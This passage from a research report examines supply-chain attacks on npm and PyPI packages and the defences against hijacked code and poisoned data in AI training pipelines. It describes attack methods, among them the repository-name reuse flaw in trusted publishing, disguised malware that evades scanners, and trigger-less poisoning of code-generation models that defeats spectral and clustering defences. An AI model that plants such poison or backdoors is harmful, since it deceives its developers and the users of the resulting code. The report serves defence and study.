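Mercor is the only case with a serious claim that training data or methods were exposed. The claim would be confirmed if Mercor or one of its customers identified the stolen files as their own. Confirming that data had been altered would be harder, because someone would need to find a changed record and show that an intruder had changed it.

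### How much the lack of reports is worth

Security companies can obtain a copy of a malicious package and study it in detail, but normally only the victim and the investigators it hires can inspect the victim's training data and models. The victim decides how much to publish. OpenAI, Mercor and LiteLLM all brought in outside investigators, but the public mostly has the companies' own summaries.

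A company's statement that it found no tampering is stronger evidence if the company ran a check that would have revealed tampering. OpenAI checked its published applications for unauthorised changes, and LiteLLM compared earlier releases with the matching commits in its source repository. Both checks provide good evidence about software, but neither would have detected a few hundred altered documents in a training set.

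Some evidence may also be gone. In October the attacker deleted records of the jobs that published the malicious LiteLLM release, which left investigators with fewer logs. The malware could also download code that was never in the published package.

Public reports are likely to include a larger share of thefts than of alterations to training data. Extortionists have a reason to publicise a theft, to pressure the victim to pay, while someone who had poisoned a training set would want to keep it secret. Data-breach laws mostly concern personal information, so they might not require a company to disclose that it had discovered altered training text.

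Whether the public would have heard about altered training data depends heavily on how likely victims are to find and disclose it. Suppose that intruders had altered training data at 25 of the organisations exposed in March, a number chosen only for illustration. If each victim independently had a 5% chance of finding and disclosing the change, there would be a 28% chance that the public had heard of none of them. With a 50% chance of disclosure each, that would fall to about 1 in 34 million. Nobody has measured the real chance of disclosure, but without routine checks of training data it is probably much closer to 5% than to 50%.

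The attackers' behaviour is better evidence that such alterations are rare. They tested cloud keys within hours and tried to extort victims, both of which can make money quickly. Poisoning an unfamiliar model is harder, and any profit would come much later. But this reasoning applies to criminals who want money, and a more patient or politically motivated attacker might choose differently.

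## Which defences work against which route?

Each defence interrupts one step of an attack. Phishing-resistant logins don't keep poisoned data out of a stranger's repository, for example, and filtering training text doesn't stop a malicious program from running when a package is installed. Registries and installers have added many protections since the 2025 attacks, but methods for finding poisoned data in a training corpus are much less developed.

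### Harder logins

Josh Junon lost control of his npm account after a fake npm site collected his login details. With a passkey, the user has no code to type into such a site. Instead, the user's phone or computer signs a challenge from the website with a secret key. The signature is tied to the site's address, so one made for npmjs.help would not work at npmjs.com.

In *Strengthening npm security* (2025), GitHub, which owns npm, advised maintainers to use passkeys and said it would revoke npm's older long-lived tokens that November. Logging in now produces a token that typically lasts two hours. But The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) warns that an attacker who phishes a login can still publish malware within minutes, and that maintainers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step. The keyv worm was spreading with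 stolen npm tokens as late as August 2026.

Since June 2026, npm has also made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, according to GitHub. The axios attacker changed the email address on Jason Saayman's account, which would now trigger this lock if npm counted the account as high-impact. The node-ipc attacker probably took over the email address already on file, so the lock might not have applied.

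Passkeys give little protection once an attacker controls the maintainer's computer, as in the axios attack, because the attacker can use the maintainer's logged-in session.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

With trusted publishing, GitHub gives each run of the release job a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The attackers who hijacked PyTorch Lightning and, in March, LiteLLM probably used stored tokens, which trusted publishing would have made unnecessary.

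A project gets the full benefit of trusted publishing only if it also deletes its old tokens. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publishing configuration per package. GitHub acknowledges in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that some maintainers therefore kept a long-lived token for releases the configuration couldn't cover.

Trusted publishing also makes the release job a more attractive target. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to push a fake release job to temporary branches. npm accepted the releases even though the attacker never changed the protected main branch.

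### The npm flaw reported in October 2026

The security company Bloom Security found that an attacker could take over some packages without stealing anything. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes the attack:

1. A maintainer authorises a GitHub repository to publish a package.
2. The maintainer later renames, transfers or deletes the repository, which frees its old name.
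3. The attacker creates a repository under that name and adds a release job with the expected filename.
4. The job requests a publishing credential. npm sees the name it was told to trust and issues one.

GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. npm did not check this number until a repository had published its first release, so the attack worked only if the authorised repository had never published the package, as The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains. GitHub (2026) had already responded to the same danger in April, when it announced that the identity its jobs present to cloud services would include permanent numbers. Otherwise, a new owner of a recycled name might inherit the old owner's access.

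Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together get over a million downloads a month. GitHub retires some popular repository names so that nobody can reuse them, and Bloom excluded these from its count. Its researchers carried out the full attack on a package of their own, but they don't know whether anyone has used it on someone else's.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes a release, and the first release ties the configuration to the permanent number. GitHub's statement to Help Net Security left it unclear whether the fix also does this for configurations that had already been used to publish. Bloom says npm's trusted publishing from GitLab has the same weakness. Maintainers can run `npm trust list` to check that they still own every repository they have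 authorised.

### What a valid attestation proves

The malicious TanStack releases carried valid provenance attestations because the attacker's code was running inside TanStack's release job. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for building software, explains that the attestations correctly identified the repository, the release job and the main branch.

npm's attestations meet SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of each build. Level 3 adds isolation: one build must not be able to tamper with a cache that another uses, and no step in a build may reach the signing key. Some reports credited the TanStack releases with Level 3, but SLSA says the build service did not meet those conditions, and that one that did would have prevented this attack. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared release job, so they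 have to trust whoever controls that job.

GitHub has since restricted the ability of less trusted jobs to change shared caches, which closes the path the TanStack attacker used.

In September 2026, an attacker hijacked dforge-mcp, an npm package that runs as a server for AI tools. The attacker could already commit code to the project's main branch, and changed the release job so that any commit would start it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the malicious release had a valid attestation and was the package's latest version for about 35 minutes.

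A user who checks only that an attestation is valid would accept releases from all four cases below. Each case would need a different additional check.

| Case | Source named in the attestation | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | The correct repository and main branch | An alarm when a failed release job publishes something |
| Red Hat | Presumably a temporary branch | A rule that releases must come from the main branch |
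| dforge-mcp | The attacker's commit on the main branch | Independent review before a commit can be released |
| Bloom's test | A repository that had reused an old name | Comparison with the project's current repository |

The last check could fail if the package's page still links to the old address, because the names would then match.

Defenders can learn more from a missing attestation than from a valid one. Raj found that the keyv worm typically spread through releases without attestations, and GitHub says the community investigates when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing. But a missing attestation is a warning sign only for packages that normally have them, which Solarin and colleagues found to be a small minority.

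SLSA also suggests that independent organisations rebuild packages from source and compare the results. A rebuild from TanStack's main branch would have differed from the malicious releases. For most packages, though, routine build differences would raise too many false alarms.

### Stopping a release at the registry

A quarantine prevents further downloads but can't help anyone who has already installed the release. It may not keep the attacker out either, as the second malicious release of agent-framework showed.

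npm introduced staged publishing in May 2026 so that maintainers could stop a release before anyone downloads it. An automated job can submit the release, but a maintainer must approve it with two-factor authentication before it becomes available. Since September, npm has also required its malware scan to finish before a maintainer can approve a staged release. If TanStack had used staged publishing, a credential copied from the release job would not have been enough to publish. Maintainers have to turn the feature on, and an attacker who controls a maintainer's computer might still be able to approve a release.

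Automated scanners have to check a very large number of harmless uploads. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues report in *One Detector Fits All* that PyPI started a scanning trial in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Their detector can be set to different levels of caution, and they tested two settings for 37 days each.

| | PyPI setting | Company setting |
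|---|---|---|
| Target false-alarm rate | 0.1% | 10% |
| Packages examined | 91,949 | 1,596 |
| Average false alarms per day | 2.18 | 1.24 |

At the PyPI setting, the detector also found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day, so slightly more than half of its alarms were correct. PyPI received about 2,500 packages a day during the test, so a 10% false-alarm rate would have produced about 250 false alarms a day. A company that checks only the packages it uses can use the more sensitive setting, while a registry has to accept missing more malware.

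Attackers can also disguise their code to avoid detection. Montaruli and colleagues encoded web addresses, split up commands and rewrote function calls without changing what the malware did. The disguised packages evaded several existing detectors 87.42% of the time. Training the new detector on such examples made it 2.5 times as robust but slightly worse at finding undisguised malware.

### Fixed versions and checksums

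A developer can avoid an unexpected update by fixing the exact version of each package. A lockfile records these versions, usually with a checksum (a hash of the file's contents), and the installer rejects any downloaded file whose checksum doesn't match. A project locked to axios 1.14.0 would not have switched to 1.14.1 on the night of the attack.

The checksum in a lockfile shows only that the file is the one the developer originally locked. If a developer created or updated the lockfile during an attack, installs that use it will keep fetching the malicious release for as long as a copy is available. Pinning a tool to a version tag gives less protection, because an attacker can move the tag to other code, as happened with Trivy. SLSA recommends identifying the tools in an automated job by a checksum of their contents instead.

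These precautions have to work unattended, because AI coding agents now install packages too. Bloom estimates that agents install almost 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period gives other people time to discover malware. Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies, has waited until a new release is at least three days old before proposing it. The malicious axios, node-ipc, TanStack and Ultralytics releases were all removed well within that time. But the false torchtriton package was on PyPI for about five days, and the backdoor in xz lasted about five weeks. Dependabot's wait also doesn't protect a developer who installs the latest version directly from npm.

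Waiting is risky when a release fixes a security flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then exploit it in programs that haven't yet updated. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately. A smaller risk remains, because a maintainer may fix a flaw without announcing it, and Dependabot would then delay the fix as it does ordinary updates.

A waiting period also depends on somebody finding the malware. Automated scanners can do this without waiting for victims, as when Socket flagged node-ipc within minutes. But a user discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because it froze his computer. If everyone waited three days and the scanners missed the malware, the first victims would be infected three days later.

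### Turning off installation scripts

npm version 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts unless the user approves them. This would block the scripts that started the axios, keyv and Red Hat malware. Some legitimate packages need such scripts, so a developer who approves one for a trusted package could still be infected if somebody later hijacks that package.

Older versions of npm could run an attacker's code even with scripts turned off. A dependency stored in a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the program npm used to fetch it (GitHub, *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). By default, version 12 also blocks Git dependencies, which the TanStack and AntV attackers had both used.

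The protection ends when installation is complete, because npm isn't involved when a program later imports a library and runs its code. The malicious code in the node-ipc and PyTorch Lightning releases ran on import. Python runs the startup files in the LiteLLM and agent-framework releases without an import. Disabling all startup files would break legitimate tools that rely on them.

On PyPI, much malware still runs during installation. In *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), Ryan, Ifti and colleagues examined 370 malicious Python packages line by line. They found 86% of the suspicious features in setup.py, a file that can run when Python builds a package from source. Accepting only wheels, which are already built, would keep setup.py from running during installation. But the sample came from a general collection of malicious packages, and hijacked releases may behave differently, as those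 of LiteLLM, Lightning and agent-framework did.

### Filtering hijacked code out of a corpus

A corpus builder can wait much longer than a software developer before using new code. The builder could store a snapshot for a month, then remove any files that have since disappeared from their source or appeared in a security advisory. This should catch most hijacked releases. The resulting model would know slightly less about recent software, and the delay would not help against planted poison that nobody had noticed by then.

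The code's age has to come from the archive's own records, because an attacker can keep a commit's old author date, as happened in the March 2026 attack on Python repositories.

Several public collections of malicious packages could help with the matching. Ryan and colleagues cite one of more than 10,000 PyPI packages and a similar one from Datadog. Datadog's also separates hijacked packages from those created to carry malware. A corpus builder could search for exact copies by checksum and for edited copies by comparing text.

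These lists usually identify a malicious package without showing which lines are harmful. In the packages that Ryan and colleagues examined, only 7.1% of the lines were malicious, so deleting every matching file would also remove a lot of harmless code. Finding the harmful lines by hand took the team 75 to 120 minutes per package. Entries can also be late. When researchers described the dforge-mcp attack 11 days after it happened, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an entry for it.

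### Scanning repositories for malware

BigCode scanned The Stack v2 for the patterns of known malware. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks at what the code does and can therefore find new malware. MalTotal first searches a repository for sensitive operations, such as running a command or sending data over the internet. For each one, it traces backwards to the code that controls the operation or supplies its data. A language model then judges whether the extracted code is malicious.

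The extracts matter because whole repositories can be too long and contain distracting material. In a preliminary test on 250 malicious samples, a quarter of the repositories were too long for the model. The model missed 4.1% of the malware in the full repositories it could analyse, but only 0.5% when given extracts that researchers had prepared by hand. For JavaScript, the miss rate fell from 16.3% to 2.0%. The test contained no harmless code, so it could not measure false alarms.

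In the main evaluation, MalTotal achieved an average F1 score of 93.1% across five programming languages. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of malware found:

*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*)

This score doesn't translate directly into an error rate for a real corpus, because precision depends on how common malware is. Suppose 5,000 of a million repositories were malicious and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, about twice the number of malicious repositories. A corpus builder could leave out every flagged repository and lose only about 1% of the harmless ones, but a registry that blocked genuine releases at that rate would disrupt many people's work.

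Zhao and colleagues also scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories and found 564 malicious ones that were previously unknown. The scan cost $338, or about 0.28 cents per repository. At the same rate, scanning the 224 million repositories crawled for The Stack v3 would cost about $630,000.

### Why scanners miss poison

Scanning for malware doesn't stop an attacker who plants code that looks ordinary. MalTotal starts its analysis from sensitive operations, but a false comment or a line that never runs may contain none. Even insecure code may not be malicious, since many honest programmers have written code that is open to SQL injection.

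*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested defences against an attack of this kind. The training data paired descriptions of programming tasks with Python code. For some tasks, the attack kept the description but replaced the secure code with an insecure version that did the same job. The model would learn to write insecure code for similar requests, even without a trigger.

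The dataset contained 1,610 pairs, including 375 tasks with both secure and insecure versions. Improta poisoned three small models and tried three methods of finding the poison:

- **Spectral signatures** look for samples that stand out in the model's internal representation of the data.
- **Activation clustering** divides the samples into two groups according to the activity they produce in the model, in the hope that one group will be the poison.
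- **Static analysis** searches the code for known security flaws without running it. Improta used a program called Semgrep.

None of the methods worked reliably. The first two failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, probably because the poison had no shared trigger to make it stand out. Semgrep missed some insecure code and flagged some secure code.

Static analysis could still be useful, because removing insecure code improves the training data whether or not somebody wrote it deliberately. But an attacker can test insecure samples with the same scanner as the corpus builder and publish only those it misses, as the *CodeBreaker* experiment did.

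Improta fine-tuned encoder-decoder models, the largest with only a few hundred million parameters, on a small dataset. The same methods might perform differently on the much larger models companies use now. They would also need more computation, since two of the three require training or running a model on the suspect data first.

### Protecting the training pipeline

People who run a training pipeline should assume that some package will eventually be malicious. The most important precaution is to keep the machines that install new software separate from those that hold the corpus and train the model. In March, LiteLLM's build did not separate its security scanner from its publishing tokens. A data loader should have read-only access to the corpus, and each credential should expire soon after the job ends.

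Blocking outbound connections prevents malware from sending out stolen keys or downloading more code. The block has to cover DNS queries, which the node-ipc and torchtriton malware both used to send out data. GitHub has begun testing a firewall for its automated jobs, but so far the firewall only records outgoing traffic. Blocking connections doesn't stop malware from altering data on the machine where it is running.

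Checksums can reveal changes to a stored dataset. The developer computes them when the corpus is complete, keeps them where an intruder can't edit them, and checks the files against them before training. This would detect a file that an attacker had replaced using a stolen Hugging Face token. It would not detect poison that was already in the corpus when the checksums were computed, or changes that malware in the data loader made to documents after the check. An attack that only reorders the data would leave every file intact, so to detect it, developers would have to compare the order the model received with the order they intended.

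A developer can also sign the finished weights with a secret key, so that anyone who loads them can check that nobody has altered them since. But if the malware had added a backdoor during training, the signature would still be valid. TanStack's attestations had the same weakness.

Official guidance recommends several of these measures. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. They advise developers to use reliable sources, record where data came from, and use checksums to verify the data during storage and transfer. They also recommend digital signatures for approved changes, encryption, strict access controls and regular risk assessments. To counter poisoning, they suggest looking for anomalies and removing suspicious data before training. Improta's results suggest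 that this filtering could miss poisoned data that has no trigger.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Route blocked | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Phishing of maintainers | A fake site cannot reuse the signature | Malware on the maintainer's computer |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of stored publishing tokens | Credentials expire within minutes | Capture of TanStack's release job; reused repository names |
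| Provenance attestations | Uploads from outside the normal release process | Most later keyv releases had none | Valid attestations on malicious TanStack releases |
| Registry scanning and quarantine | Further downloads of detected malware | 2.48 malicious packages and 2.18 false alarms a day in a PyPI test | Disguised malware; earlier installations |
| Fixed versions and checksums | Unexpected updates | Would have kept locked projects on clean axios | Lockfiles created during an attack |
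| Three-day wait | Installation soon after publication | Longer than the axios and TanStack attacks lasted | xz; delayed security fixes |
| Installation scripts off | Code that runs during installation | Would have blocked the axios and keyv scripts | Code that runs on import or at startup |
| Delayed snapshots and lists of malware | Hijacked code in a corpus | Most known hijacked releases disappear within days | Unreported attacks and planted poison |
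| Malware scanning of a corpus | Malicious programs in a corpus | Average F1 of 93.1% for MalTotal | Misleading comments and insecure code |
| Poison detection | Planted poison | Moderate success in earlier work with triggers | Unreliable without a trigger in Improta's tests |
| Isolation and limited credentials | Movement from an infected machine to data or weights | No measured rate | Malware on a machine that needs access to the data |
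| Blocked outbound connections | Theft and further downloads | No measured rate | Connections left open, such as DNS; changes made locally |
| Dataset checksums and signed weights | Later changes to stored files | Any change to a file alters its checksum | Poison or a backdoor present before signing |
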